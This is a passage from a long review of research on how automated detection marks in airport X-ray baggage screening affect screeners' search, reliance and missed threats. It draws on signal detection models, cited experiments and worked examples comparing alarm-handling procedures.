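In half of the experiment, people also had an aid that judged 85% of the bags correctly. It showed a red or green circle before each bag and then a border of the same colour around the display, to give a verdict on the whole bag without a location. Because the aid marked no spot, its effect on people's search can't have come from a mark capturing their gaze, using up their limited search time or leading them to stop searching once they had dealt with it.

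People uncovered slightly less of the harmless bags when they had the aid. On average they uncovered 47% of the display for harmless bags and 27% for bags with a weapon, where they could stop once they had found it. The gap was 22 percentage points without the aid and 18 with it, which suggests that the aid reduced the search of harmless bags by about two to four points. The reduction was probably larger on bags with a green verdict, because the average also includes false alarms. In each block of 60 images, the aid gave 8 of the 30 harmless bags a red verdict, and people had no reason to cut those searches short.

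Accuracy was 86.3% with the aid and 88.3% without it. People found about 90% of the weapons either way, but the share of harmless bags they cleared fell from about 87% without the aid to 83% with it. These shares can be calculated from overall accuracy and the difference in accuracy between weapon bags and harmless ones, which Rieger and colleagues also report. The aid raised many false alarms, and people accepted some of them. Their sensitivity did not change detectably.

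The experiment can't show whether the shorter search made people miss weapons that the aid had missed. The aid missed only one weapon per block, near the end, so each person had only two such weapons to find in the whole experiment, and the analysis doesn't separate them from the others. In a typical block with the aid, people missed about three of the 30 weapons. The aid had correctly marked 29, so at least two of those three were in bags with a red border.

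The window method also has drawbacks. It removes peripheral vision, which helped McCarley and colleagues' participants find knives they never fixated. Rieger and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because people find it difficult to identify objects away from where they are looking. People also move their hands more slowly than their eyes, and the rectangle can pass over a gun without the person looking at it. If someone uncovers a gun and then clears the bag, researchers can't tell from this method whether the person failed to notice the gun or noticed it and dismissed it.

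Interviews with students in Beijing fit the reassurance explanation. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave 18 graduate students software that marked weapons in subway passengers' bags. The students were in groups of six, and the software's reliability differed between groups. Those whose software was right 70% of the time felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully, while those with 90%-reliable software were willing to follow its advice. However, the study had no gaze data, and people's accounts of their own searching are weak evidence.

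### Where the time goes

Capture is the best supported of the five explanations, but it can't produce a miss by itself. In Drew and colleagues' search for letters, participants' eyes reached marked targets more than a second before unmarked ones. However, a screener who looks at the charger first and then inspects everything else will still come to the knife later.

The order in which people search an image matters once time runs short. Rieger and colleagues put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image, and people came to find weapons there faster. With ten seconds per image, they were just as accurate when the weapon was somewhere else. With five seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when it was somewhere else. A frame is a much stronger hint about where to look first, so unmarked threats are probably missed because the frame draws attention and time is limited.

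Several results suggest that people may keep to a time budget, spending roughly the same total time on each search. Drew and colleagues' observers took as long with marks as without them. In the chocolate experiments, observers spent time on a misplaced box and less on the rest of the mould, and the total hardly changed. The screeners tested by Huegli and colleagues took about as long whether or not their software produced miscues. They used far less than the time allowed on bags with a bomb, so if they were keeping to a budget, they had set it themselves.

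People don't always stick to one. In a study by Matsumoto and colleagues, radiologists took longer over chest X-rays with correct boxes, though the order of the sessions may explain some of the difference.

Equal response times are also consistent with early stopping. After examining a frame for an extra second, a screener might stop because they have run out of their usual time or because they have already reached a decision. The total response time would be the same in both cases.

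### Missing a second target after finding the first

In the 1960s, researchers noticed that radiologists who found one abnormality in an image were more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the first find satisfied radiologists, who then stopped looking. Psychologists now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses". Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may likewise cause screeners to stop searching.

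The evidence reviewed in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* does not support the theory behind the old name very well. If radiologists stopped at the first find, they should finish sooner when an image contains two abnormalities than when it contains one, since they would come across one of the two sooner. In the first test, they took about as long with two as with one. A later study found shorter searches with two, but its readers ran out of time on more than 80% of the images. In an eye-tracking experiment, people looking for the letter T among L shapes rarely stopped immediately after finding the first T.

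There is still some evidence that people miss second targets because they stop searching too soon. People who spent less time searching after a first find missed more second targets, even when the researchers controlled for general attentiveness. People who expected a second target also searched for longer, but screeners almost never expect any threat, let alone a second.

The review describes two other theories, and both could apply to marks. According to one, finding a target prepares people to see more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed the second target more often when it differed from the first, and least often when the two were identical. A screener who has just examined a framed block of orange organic material may therefore be poorly prepared to see a thin blue blade.

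The other theory is that the first target keeps occupying attention and memory. People found more second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen after they had found it. They were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it between 200 and 500 milliseconds after reaching the first, a lapse known as the attentional blink. If marks have the same effect, someone could look directly at a threat beside the mark and fail to notice it. Eye-tracking data would look much the same if they had noticed the item but needed stronger evidence to call it a threat.

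Gaze records suggest that misses have a mixture of causes. In one chest X-ray study described in the review, readers had fixated about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Wu and Wolfe cite another study, which examined abnormalities missed after a first one had been found. Very few of these misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. Among non-experts searching for letters, search errors were the largest group, at 37.8%. Radiologists know where to look but have difficulty telling a tumour from normal tissue, whereas the letter T is easy to recognise once seen. Baggage screening probably falls somewhere between the two.

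Radiologists missed some abnormalities because they became more reluctant to report anything else after finding the first one. Later studies with digital chest images showed this reluctance, since hits and false alarms both fell after a first find.

All of this is only an analogy for miscues, because a screener who rightly dismisses a frame has not found a threat and so has less to be satisfied with. Two studies in the review are closer to automated marking, but their results conflict. In one, radiologists missed more second abnormalities when an injected dye made parts of the image stand out, possibly because they neglected the parts without dye. In the other, software marks on chest X-rays made no difference to such misses. The chocolate experiments are closer still. Most participants kept searching after looking at a misplaced box, though often not for long enough.

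### Hard leftovers

People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the targets they have yet to find are harder than average. This can bias the results of research on second targets, and the same statistical problem applies to marks.

Suppose people find target A 70% of the time and target B 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. When they find both, they find A second in 80% of cases. Out of 100 images, they find B and then A in about 50 (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8), and B alone in 27 (0.9 × 0.3). Their hit rate for A after finding B is

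$$\frac{0.504}{0.504 + 0.27} \approx 65\%.$$

That is five percentage points below 70%, even though finding B did not hurt their performance. When researchers corrected for this selection, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

Real software creates a similar selection effect if it marks the easy threats and misses the hard ones. A fair test would compare how often screeners find the same threat in the same bag with and without the software.

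### Looking at the threat and asking for more

Screeners can be right to require more evidence before sending a bag to secondary search when the software has marked nothing. In the opening example, the odds against a bomb are 99 to 1 before the software analyses a bag, and 368 to 1 if it then marks nothing.

Signal detection theory gives the amount. According to *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a 2025 experiment on decision aids, the ideal position of the response criterion is

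$$c^* = \frac{\ln\left[(1-p)/p\right]}{d'},$$

where p is the probability of a threat given the aid's signal. This version treats both kinds of error as equally costly. Missing a bomb is obviously far worse than opening a harmless bag, and that changes where the bar should be, but it doesn't change how far the software's silence should move it.

A screener exactly as good as the software, with a d′ of 2.15, should raise their threshold for reporting a bomb in an unmarked bag by ln(368/99)/2.15, or 0.61 standard deviations. If their errors are unrelated to the software's, their hit rate for unmarked bombs falls from 75% to about 53%, and their false-alarm rate on unmarked bags falls from 7% to below 2%. They miss nearly twice as many unmarked bombs even though they search as carefully as before and reason perfectly. But they also accept weaker evidence when the software marks something.

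### How people combine two opinions

Real people do not reason this well. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran three experiments in which a total of 113 people judged whether a patch of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because the split was 52 to 48. In half of the main trials, people first saw the answer of an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time.

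The aid helped, raising d′ by about half a unit in each experiment. To see how much it could have helped, the researchers used each person's unaided score to predict their aided score under seven models of combining the person's judgment with the aid's output. The last column gives the range of each model's errors across the three experiments, and a positive number means people did worse than the model predicted.

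| Model | What the person does | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, with more weight on the better judge | 0.97 to 1.06 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both with equal weight | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Moves their own bar by the ideal amount after each verdict | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Either says yes | Answers "yes" if they or the aid would | 0.40 to 0.52 |
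| Best decides | Always follows the better judge | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on 93% of trials | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Coin flip | Picks at random when they and the aid disagree | −0.31 to −0.23 |

Probability matching came closest. It assumes that people defer to the aid at random, as often as the aid is right, and go by their own judgement the rest of the time. If r is the aid's reliability, then

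$$H_{\text{team}} = r\,H_{\text{aid}} + (1-r)\,H_{\text{person}}.$$

This is a poor strategy because people who could see that the aid outperformed them would have scored higher by always following it.

The probability matching model fits people's overall score much better than their responses on individual trials. After a "yes" or a "no" from the aid, people favoured its answer far less than the model predicts, so they reached about the predicted score in some other way.

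Someone who defers to the aid on 93% of trials will find a threat the aid has not marked only if they ignore the aid on that trial and also spot the threat. If they can find 80% of threats without the aid, they will find 0.07 × 80%, or about 6%, of the unmarked ones. If they instead flipped a coin to decide whether to defer, they would find 40%.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) reports three experiments in which people looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of baggage, with and without text verdicts from a 93%-reliable aid. Their aided performance was closest to the coin-flip model, in which a person defers to the aid half the time. This was the least efficient model in the comparison. Whether the verdict came before or after the image made little difference, and neither did how common knives were.

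In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners found at least 60% of the bombs that the software had missed. Screeners can't find a bomb if they simply accept the software's judgment that there isn't one, so they could have deferred to it on at most 40% of those bags. Coin flipping is therefore too pessimistic a model of these screeners, at least for unmarked bombs.

People may also switch between strategies. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) had people judge numerical readings with the help of an automated aid. In the best-fitting model, people sometimes defer to the aid outright and sometimes adjust their decision threshold, though by less than they should.

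None of these models includes gaze. A screener who defers to the software may have stopped looking, or may have looked at everything and then accepted the software's judgement over their own. The little gaze evidence on targets the software left unmarked supports the second explanation more. In the chocolate experiments and in Taib and colleagues' mammogram study, gaze hardly changed when the software missed something, and the mammogram readers also became more reluctant to report cancer. Rieger and colleagues' novices searched less, so reassurance and greater reluctance to report a target may both contribute.

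### Are screeners complacent?

Researchers often blame complacency, meaning that people trust the software too much and check too little. Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners were not complacent, because they accepted most of the correct alarms and rejected most of the wrong ones. The screeners' trust in the software was also low, at about 3 on a seven-point scale. Only 48 of the 80 alarms were correct, and Huegli and colleagues think people cannot become complacent with software that is wrong so often.

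Telling correct alarms from false ones shows that a screener examined the framed objects, but not that they searched the rest of the image. A screener who inspected every frame carefully and looked at nothing else would judge every alarm correctly and miss every unmarked threat.

The software was also much more reliable when it left a bag unmarked than when it raised an alarm. Of the 454 bags without a frame, only 16 contained a bomb, so more than 96% were free of bombs. A screener could therefore distrust the frames and still become complacent about bags without them. The screeners found most of the unmarked bombs, which is better evidence against general complacency because they had to search unframed bags to find them.

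Missing more threats than before isn't proof of complacency either, because the ideal screener in the worked example also misses more. To show complacency, a study would have to find that people check less than the software's reliability justifies. In experiments on decision aids, people tend to rely on the aid too little on average. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tested 127 people and found that they made too little use of good advice, falling furthest short of ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. But people can rely on an aid too little on average and still follow it when it is wrong.

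### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would track working screeners' gaze while they searched three versions of the same bags. In the first, a label would say that the software was switched off. In the second, the software would be on but would have marked nothing. In the third, it would have marked a harmless object some distance from the threat. Each screener would see each bag once, and the versions would rotate between screeners so that hard-to-find threats would not be concentrated in one condition. Other bags would carry correct marks so that screeners would still find the software believable.

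The "off" and "no mark" versions differ only in their label, so any difference in results comes from what screeners infer when the software marks nothing. If the missing mark reassures them, they would finish sooner and fixate fewer of the threats. If it makes them require stronger evidence before reporting a threat, they would look at the threats as often and for as long as in the "off" version but report fewer, and they would also raise fewer false alarms. Screeners should rate their suspicion on a scale as well as answer yes or no, to show whether they can still tell threats from harmless objects.

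For miscues, the researchers could vary how hard the marked object is to dismiss, using a shoe in some bags and a tangle of chargers in others. If screeners work to a time budget, a harder object leaves less time for the rest of the bag, and total viewing time stays the same. If they stop early, total viewing time grows by the extra time spent on the object, because they move on to the next bag soon after dismissing it, whether it was easy or hard.

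Delaying the mark for a few seconds would test whether screeners miss unmarked threats because the mark draws their eyes away. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first and saw the marks afterwards, with no increase in false alarms. Eye tracking could show whether that benefit comes from an undisturbed first search.

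The experiment would be large. With 60 screeners and 20 threats per version, it could measure a change in the share of threats fixated to within about five percentage points, if screeners don't differ too much in how they respond to marks. To be believable, the software has to mark most threats correctly. At a hit rate of 75%, the 40 unmarked threats require another 120 with correct marks, and the "off" version adds 20, for a total of 180. If 24% of bags contain a threat, as in Huegli and colleagues' experiment, each screener has to view 750 images, which takes about 75 minutes at six seconds each. At 3%, which is closer to what screeners meet at work when the machine projects fictional threats, each has to view 6,000 images, which takes ten hours. The shorter experiment could easily fail to detect reassurance, because frequent threats give people a reason to keep searching.

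## What makes the cost of marks larger or smaller?

Marks probably do most harm when threats are rare and hard to recognise. People rely more on accurate software, but it also leaves fewer threats unmarked, and this benefit usually outweighs the harm from greater reliance. Studies of other conditions, such as the form of the advice and what people know about the software, have mostly measured overall performance. Of the experiments below, only the one on rare targets tracked eye movements, and its participants were students searching for letters.

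### How often the software is right

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 screeners with three simulated versions of an EDSCB. The screeners searched for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which are harder to recognise than complete bombs. The first version resembled software then in use. The second had a higher threshold, so it gave fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third worked like the first but analysed only a quarter of the bags, and screeners couldn't predict which ones.

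CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) contains Huegli's own account of the results. The table adds three rows, marked with an asterisk, calculated on the assumption that about 9% of the images contained explosives. The published shares of correct alarms imply this figure.

| | Usual software | Fewer false alarms | On for a quarter of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
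| Correct verdicts overall* | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| d′* | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Alarms that were correct | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Alarms that screeners accepted | 28% | 48% | 32% |
| Unframed bags with explosives* | 2% | 4% | 8% |

The third version missed four out of five explosives but was still more accurate than the first, because most bags were harmless. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend reporting d′ and positive predictive value for such software, instead of accuracy alone.

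Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. With the usual software, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so screeners and software together found fewer bare explosives than the software had marked. CASRA calls this a cry-wolf effect, in which people start to ignore true alarms after many false ones.

That may be part of the explanation, but the match between the two percentages is weak evidence for it. A screener who judged every frame perfectly would accept exactly the correct alarms, so the percentages would match even though the screener ignored nothing. If screeners accepted 70% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones, whatever software they used, they would accept 28% of alarms when 30% are correct and 40% when half are correct. More than half of the rise from 28% to 48% could happen this way, without any change in trust. The dismissed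 alarms on bare explosives are better evidence, but people might also dismiss those because they can't recognise the material inside the frame.

The experiment did not measure gaze, but its results give a minimum for the share of unmarked bombs that screeners found. In all three groups, screeners and software together found between 79% and 88% of the complete bombs. The third version of the software marked only 21% of them. Even if screeners accepted all of those marks, they must have found at least (79 − 21)/79, or 73%, of the unmarked bombs. They had good reason to keep looking, since an unmarked bag was more than four times as likely to contain explosives as with the usual software.

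People follow software more closely when it is more accurate. In Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment on guns and knives, 120 students used an aid that was right on either 91% or 72% of the images. They accepted 82% of the alarms from the better aid and 67% from the worse one, and agreed with 85% of the better aid's "No target" messages and 77% of the worse one's. They also underestimated the accuracy of both aids, the better one by about 20 percentage points and the worse one by ten, so the 19-point difference between the aids seemed much smaller to them.

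This extra reliance would have to be extreme to cancel out the benefit of better software. If the software marks 75 of 100 bombs and screeners find 60% of the other 25, they miss ten. If better software marks 90, they would miss ten only if they found none of the unmarked bombs. This example counts only the kinds of threat the software is meant to detect and assumes that screeners act on the correct marks.

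### How hard the threat is to recognise

The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues with bombs inside electronic devices shows how much difficulty matters. The table compares the two groups that had the simulated software:

| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct frames dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Wrong frames accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
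| Unframed harmless images called a threat | 9% | 3% |

These figures directly measure misses of unmarked threats, and those misses were far more common in packed bags. The researchers conclude that people rely more on the software when the task is hard, because they can't tell when it is wrong.

The other rows show that screeners given packed bags answered "threat" less often in every situation, with or without a frame and with or without a bomb. Some of the extra misses may also come from a general reluctance to report anything in a cluttered image.

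For the trays, screeners with software found 58% of the marked bombs and 40% of the unmarked ones, or about 54% of all the bombs. A third group worked without software and found a smaller share overall. If the unmarked bombs were about as hard to find as the rest, the software lowered detection of them by less than 14 percentage points, and possibly not at all. Most of the misses among unmarked bombs would then have happened without the software, so the 60% miss rate is not in itself evidence of severe over-reliance.

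The same experiment helps answer whether an EDSCB makes screeners neglect weapons it isn't designed to detect, which the 2025 experiment on miscues left open. None of the images containing guns or knives had any frames. Screeners found these weapons well, and the software made no detectable difference. So screeners seem able to treat a missing frame as information about explosives only, at least when the weapons are fairly easy to recognise. In the 2025 experiment, however, a frame on a harmless object in the same bag did reduce the detection of knives.

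Time pressure probably raises the cost too, as Rieger and colleagues' experiment with novices suggests.

### Advice about a place or about the whole bag

Software can mark a suspicious place in a bag, or it can indicate only whether the whole bag looks suspicious. Advice about the whole bag can't cause a miscue, because it doesn't mark any object. But it can still wrongly reassure people about a bag that contains a threat, and it doesn't help them find the threat.

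In 2006, Wiegmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice in a simulated baggage search. According to Liechty's *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (2019), people who got a mark on the suspected place were better at telling threat bags from harmless ones, and answered faster, than people who got a verdict on the whole bag. But the comparison was hardly fair to whole-bag advice, because the verdict was a short text message that appeared only after the image had gone, so people could not look again.

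Liechty removed this problem by showing each kind of advice at the same time as the image. In each of two experiments, thirty people looked for one familiar knife, which was in half of the images. They searched without help, with a yellow circle around a suspected place, and with a coloured border around the whole image, red for "stop" and green for "pass". The advice was 90% reliable in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Each image stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second to three seconds.

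Varying the time made it possible to separate how fast people improve from how good they eventually get. Liechty fitted this curve to each person's sensitivity after t seconds:

$$d'(t) = A\left(1 - e^{-(t-I)/R}\right), \quad t > I.$$

I is the time before people do better than chance, R is how quickly they improve after that, and A is the level they would reach with unlimited time. With 90% reliable advice, A averaged 2.98 with the circle, 2.62 with the border and 2.39 without help. The circle's advantage over no help was fairly well supported, but its advantage over the border was not. Neither kind of advice changed the speed of improvement, I + R.

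A higher ceiling on d′ matters more the longer people look. If I is 0.2 seconds and R is 0.8 (invented values), the circle raises d′ from 1.51 to 1.88 after one second, a gain of 0.37, and from 2.32 to 2.89 after three seconds, a gain of 0.57. So the circle raised the accuracy people could reach, and did not only get them to the same accuracy sooner, as one might expect of a mark that draws the eyes.

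Averaged over the five viewing times, both kinds of advice improved sensitivity, and the evidence was about three to one in favour of no difference between them. At 60% reliability, neither kind helped or did detectable harm. Ignoring the border was sensible in that experiment, because advice that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of only about 0.5.

Even when the circle contained the knife only 60% of the time, it should have been some use, because it covered only about a fifth of the image. But the centre of the knife was always within 3.9° of the middle of an image about 15° across, so anyone who noticed this could look there without relying on the circle. The experiments may therefore understate how much a location mark helps, and how much a misplaced one hurts, when the threat could be anywhere in the bag.

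These results are for overall performance. The circle appeared on every image, so silent misses could not happen, and the published analysis does not separate knives inside the circle from knives outside it. Chavaillaz and colleagues had also compared location marks, whole-bag advice and an adjustable aid in 2018, at two levels of reliability. According to the team's later paper, participants detected more with the more reliable aid and tended to overestimate how often the aid failed. This detection result is also for overall performance, with no separate figure for unmarked threats.

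On average, location marks have a modest advantage over whole-bag advice, as they did in Goh's experiments with green circles and borders. It is still unclear whether they also lead people to miss more unmarked threats than whole-bag advice does.

### False alarms that look like threats

A frame around a pair of socks is easier to dismiss than one around a pen that looks like a knife. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested this difference with their 120 students. For each harmless image on which the aid might give a false alarm, they chose one object that resembled a gun or knife and another that didn't. In a pilot study, 38 people rated how plausible each object was as a threat, from 0 to 1. The plausible objects averaged only 0.40, and the implausible ones 0.25.

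Students whose aid made plausible false alarms had a d′ of 2.14, compared with 2.57 for those whose aid made implausible ones. (The paper's abstract states this the wrong way round.) The hit and false-alarm rates behind those figures are more informative. They can be worked out roughly from the average d′ and the average response criterion:

| | Plausible false alarms | Implausible false alarms |
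|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Hit rate | about 90% | about 87% |
| False-alarm rate | about 19% | about 7% |

The students with plausible false alarms wrongly reported more harmless bags, presumably because they believed some of the false frames, but they did not miss more weapons. The correction to d′ that Sterchi and colleagues recommend for screeners shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.43 to about 0.16.

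This evidence is about overall performance, and mainly about unnecessary bag searches. The aid never marked a harmless object while missing a real weapon elsewhere in the bag. Such a miscue, if plausible, might take longer to dismiss and leave less time for the rest of the image. Response times on harmless bags did not differ between the groups, but false frames appeared on only 9% or 28% of those bags, depending on the aid's accuracy. An extra second on each falsely marked bag would have raised the average by about 0.1 or 0.3 seconds, too little to detect given how much these students differed.

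Chavaillaz and colleagues point out that as software improves, it should stop marking harmless items such as socks, and its remaining false alarms will look more like real weapons. Each false alarm may then be harder for a screener to judge, even though there are fewer of them.

### Experience and trust

Experience changes how people use marks, but not necessarily how much they say they trust them. In the 2019 comparison by Chavaillaz and colleagues, the 15 screeners and 15 students with an aid gave it similar trust ratings, 4.3 and 4.0 out of 7. Yet the screeners agreed with 96% of its "No target" messages, and the students with only 88%. The screeners were right to agree, because this aid never overlooked a weapon. Students who reported more trust also accepted more alarms, but the screeners' ratings had no visible connection with their behavior. Only 12 screeners used the aid, so the study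 could have missed a moderate connection. However, Huegli and colleagues also found no clear connection among 59 screeners in 2022.

The 2019 results contain a clue about miscues as well. Hit rates worked out from the average d′ and criterion are higher than the shares of weapons that people located correctly, and the gap is larger with the aid:

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
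|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "threat" when there was one | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| Clicked on the actual weapon | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

People gave the right answer while pointing at the wrong object more often with the aid than without it. The most likely reason is that they sometimes accepted a misplaced frame. The calculation is approximate, and there are no gaze data to confirm this explanation.

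Teaching people about the software has had little success so far. In the 2020 experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues told half the students that the aid could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. Those students detected no more weapons than the others and took about a fifth of a second longer to report one.

Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, randomly gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about APIDS. They then tested what the screeners had learned and asked them to explain correct and incorrect marks on X-ray images. The detailed information improved knowledge scores but did not improve the explanations or increase trust. Among the screeners who received it, those who liked working with technology reported more trust. The researchers suggest that screeners may need to discuss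 examples or practise with the software.

With 16 or 17 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. It did not measure threat detection or gaze, so it doesn't show whether the facts would have helped screeners find unmarked threats.

A blunt warning may work better than an explanation. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, volunteers searching mammograms were strongly warned about the consequences of the software's errors. They missed fewer cancers when the mark was wrong, made fewer false alarms on wrong marks, and did no worse when the mark was right. Wrong marks still influenced them, though less. *The message matters*, a later study of advice on mammograms, interprets such results as a sign that people search more thoroughly when they believe the software is less accurate. The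 measured improvement was in detection. Screeners who see marks all day might also stop heeding a warning.

### How rare the threats are

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without software. Kunar cites a laboratory study in which the miss rate was 7% when 50% of images had a target, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Shorter searches explain part of this, but people also need more evidence before they report a rare target. The problem also occurs in clinics, where trained readers missed a known cancer 30% of the time when researchers put the mammogram into the normal workload.

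Marks seem to do more harm when targets are rare. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) tested this in *Worse in real life*. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, thirty students searched 384 images for lines that formed a perfect T, among L shapes and imperfect Ts. Targets appeared in either 50% or 10% of the images, and students searched with and without marks at both rates. They were more likely to miss targets that the software had not marked, and this effect was larger when targets were rare.

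This is direct evidence on misses of unmarked targets. The team also tracked eye movements, but the abstract reports the cost as missed targets and doesn't show how much of it came from targets that nobody looked at. The researchers suggest that people come to expect a mark on any real target, so they demand more evidence before deciding that an unmarked item is a target.

In a second experiment, 31 new participants saw the software's assessment of an item only after clicking on it. They did no worse on unmarked targets than they would have without the software. Kunar notes that the team compared each way of showing the assessment with having no software, but did not compare the two ways directly.

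The larger cost need not be a sign of too much trust. These are the results for an ideal searcher with a d′ of 2.15 and the software from the opening example, with both kinds of error equally bad:

| Images with a threat | Threats found without software | Unmarked threats found with software | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| 10% | 52% | 29% | 23 points |
| 1% | 14% | 5% | 10 points |

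The absence of a mark raises this searcher's bar by 0.61 standard deviations every time. At 10%, the bar starts near the middle of the curve for threats, so raising it cuts off more of them. At 1%, the loss in percentage points is smaller only because the searcher already misses most threats. Screeners would not set their bar so high, but the table shows why nobody can extrapolate from a cost measured at 50% or 10% to a checkpoint.

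Most experiments on marks use far more threats than a checkpoint has. Liechty and Chavaillaz and colleagues put one in half of their images. In Huegli and colleagues' experiments, the share was 24% in 2025 and 12.5% in 2022. At work, screeners see a threat in roughly 2% to 4% of images, nearly all of them fictional threats or covert tests, and explosives in only 1% to 2%. With a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, this changes what a mark and its absence mean:

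| Images with a threat the software can detect | Marks that are correct | Unmarked images with such a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 21% |
| 24% | 77% | 8% |
| 10% | 54% | 3% |
| 2% | 18% | 0.5% |

In an experiment with threats in half of the images, one unmarked image in five contains a threat, so any feedback will soon show participants who stop searching unmarked images that they are missing threats. If only 2% of bags contain threats, a screener who clears every unmarked bag will miss a threat about once in 180 bags. Experiments with frequent threats therefore probably understate how much the absence of a mark reassures screeners, and so how often they miss threats that the system fails to mark.

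Estimates of the harm from miscues could be too high or too low. Screeners at a checkpoint learn that most marks are wrong, so they may dismiss a misplaced frame quickly and have more time for the rest of the bag. Or they may get into the habit of checking the frame, finding something harmless and clearing the bag, which is almost always the right decision.

Fictional threats could make screeners less reassured by the absence of a mark if many of the threats appear without one. Screeners would then have a reason to keep searching, and would get regular feedback when they don't. If the software marks nearly all the fictional threats, screeners learn that a bag without a mark is safe. A trial at a working checkpoint would need to record which fictional threats had marks, because the overall share of images with a threat would not reveal this difference.

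## Which ways of using marks does the evidence favour?

The evidence favours sending every bag with an explosives alarm to secondary search and having a screener search the images of all the other bags. Researchers have tested this automatic referral on working screeners. Most other ideas, such as delaying the marks or grading them by confidence, come from experiments with students and volunteers. Hardly any of these tests recorded gaze.

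| Arrangement | Threat in a bag with a mark on something else | Threat in a bag with no mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener judges each mark on the screen | Screener may dismiss the mark and clear the bag | Screener may find it | Tests with screeners |
| Every alarmed bag goes to secondary search | Officer opens the bag | Screener may find it | Tests with screeners |
| Marks show the software's confidence | Screener may dismiss a faint mark sooner | A faint mark may appear where there was none | Tests with students and volunteers |
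| Marks appear after a first search | Screener has already searched undistracted | Screener may find it, if the first search is thorough | Tests with students and volunteers |
| Screener sees only alarmed images | Screener may dismiss the mark and clear the bag | Nobody looks | Replayed airport decisions, students' opinions |

### Sending every alarmed bag to secondary search

Merks and Schwaninger (2019), in *Single-View, Multi-View and 3D Imaging for Baggage Screening*, note that some procedures for handling EDSCB alarms leave the decision to the screener (on-screen alarm resolution), while others send every alarmed bag to secondary search (automated decision).

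Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both procedures with having no software in two experiments with screeners from two international airports. Automated decision gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms than the alternatives. Experienced screeners found complete bombs well even without software, so it helped them only with bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both. These results combine marked and unmarked explosives.

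Automated decision helps because screeners often dismiss correct marks. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners dismissed about half of the correct marks on bombs inside electronic devices. The next table applies the rates from that experiment to the opening example of 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a bomb. It assumes that officers find every bomb in the bags they open, and that screeners search unmarked images equally well under both procedures.

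| | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found with on-screen alarm resolution | 54 | 39 |
| Bombs found with automated decision | 85 | 80 |
| Unmarked bombs found under either procedure (of 25) | 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Harmless bags opened with on-screen alarm resolution | 920 | 330 |
| Harmless bags opened with automated decision | 1,520 | 970 |

Automated decision finds 30 to 40 more bombs, all of which the software had marked. It doesn't help when the software misses a bomb, because a bag without an alarm gets no automatic referral and the screener has to find the bomb in the image. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend automated decision but also want screeners to keep inspecting every image carefully, because current systems miss certain bombs that only a person can find.

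Automated decision does help with miscues. In the example, officers would open the two or so bags in which the software misses a bomb but marks something else. They would also open the roughly 7% of knife bags in which an EDSCB marks something harmless.

This benefit depends on what happens at the search table, which the experiments did not simulate. An officer might test the marked object for traces of explosives, get a clean result and close the bag with the knife still inside. Requiring officers to search the whole bag after any alarm would deal with this, but it would make each search longer.

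The most serious objection to automated decision is staff time. Workshop slides on checked baggage in the United States from ALERT, a research centre at Northeastern University in Boston, allow about 20 seconds to resolve an alarm on the screen and about four minutes to open a bag. At those rates, automated decision would add roughly 40 hours of work per 10,000 bags in the example. Cabin bags are smaller, so the true figure is probably lower, but passengers are waiting for them.

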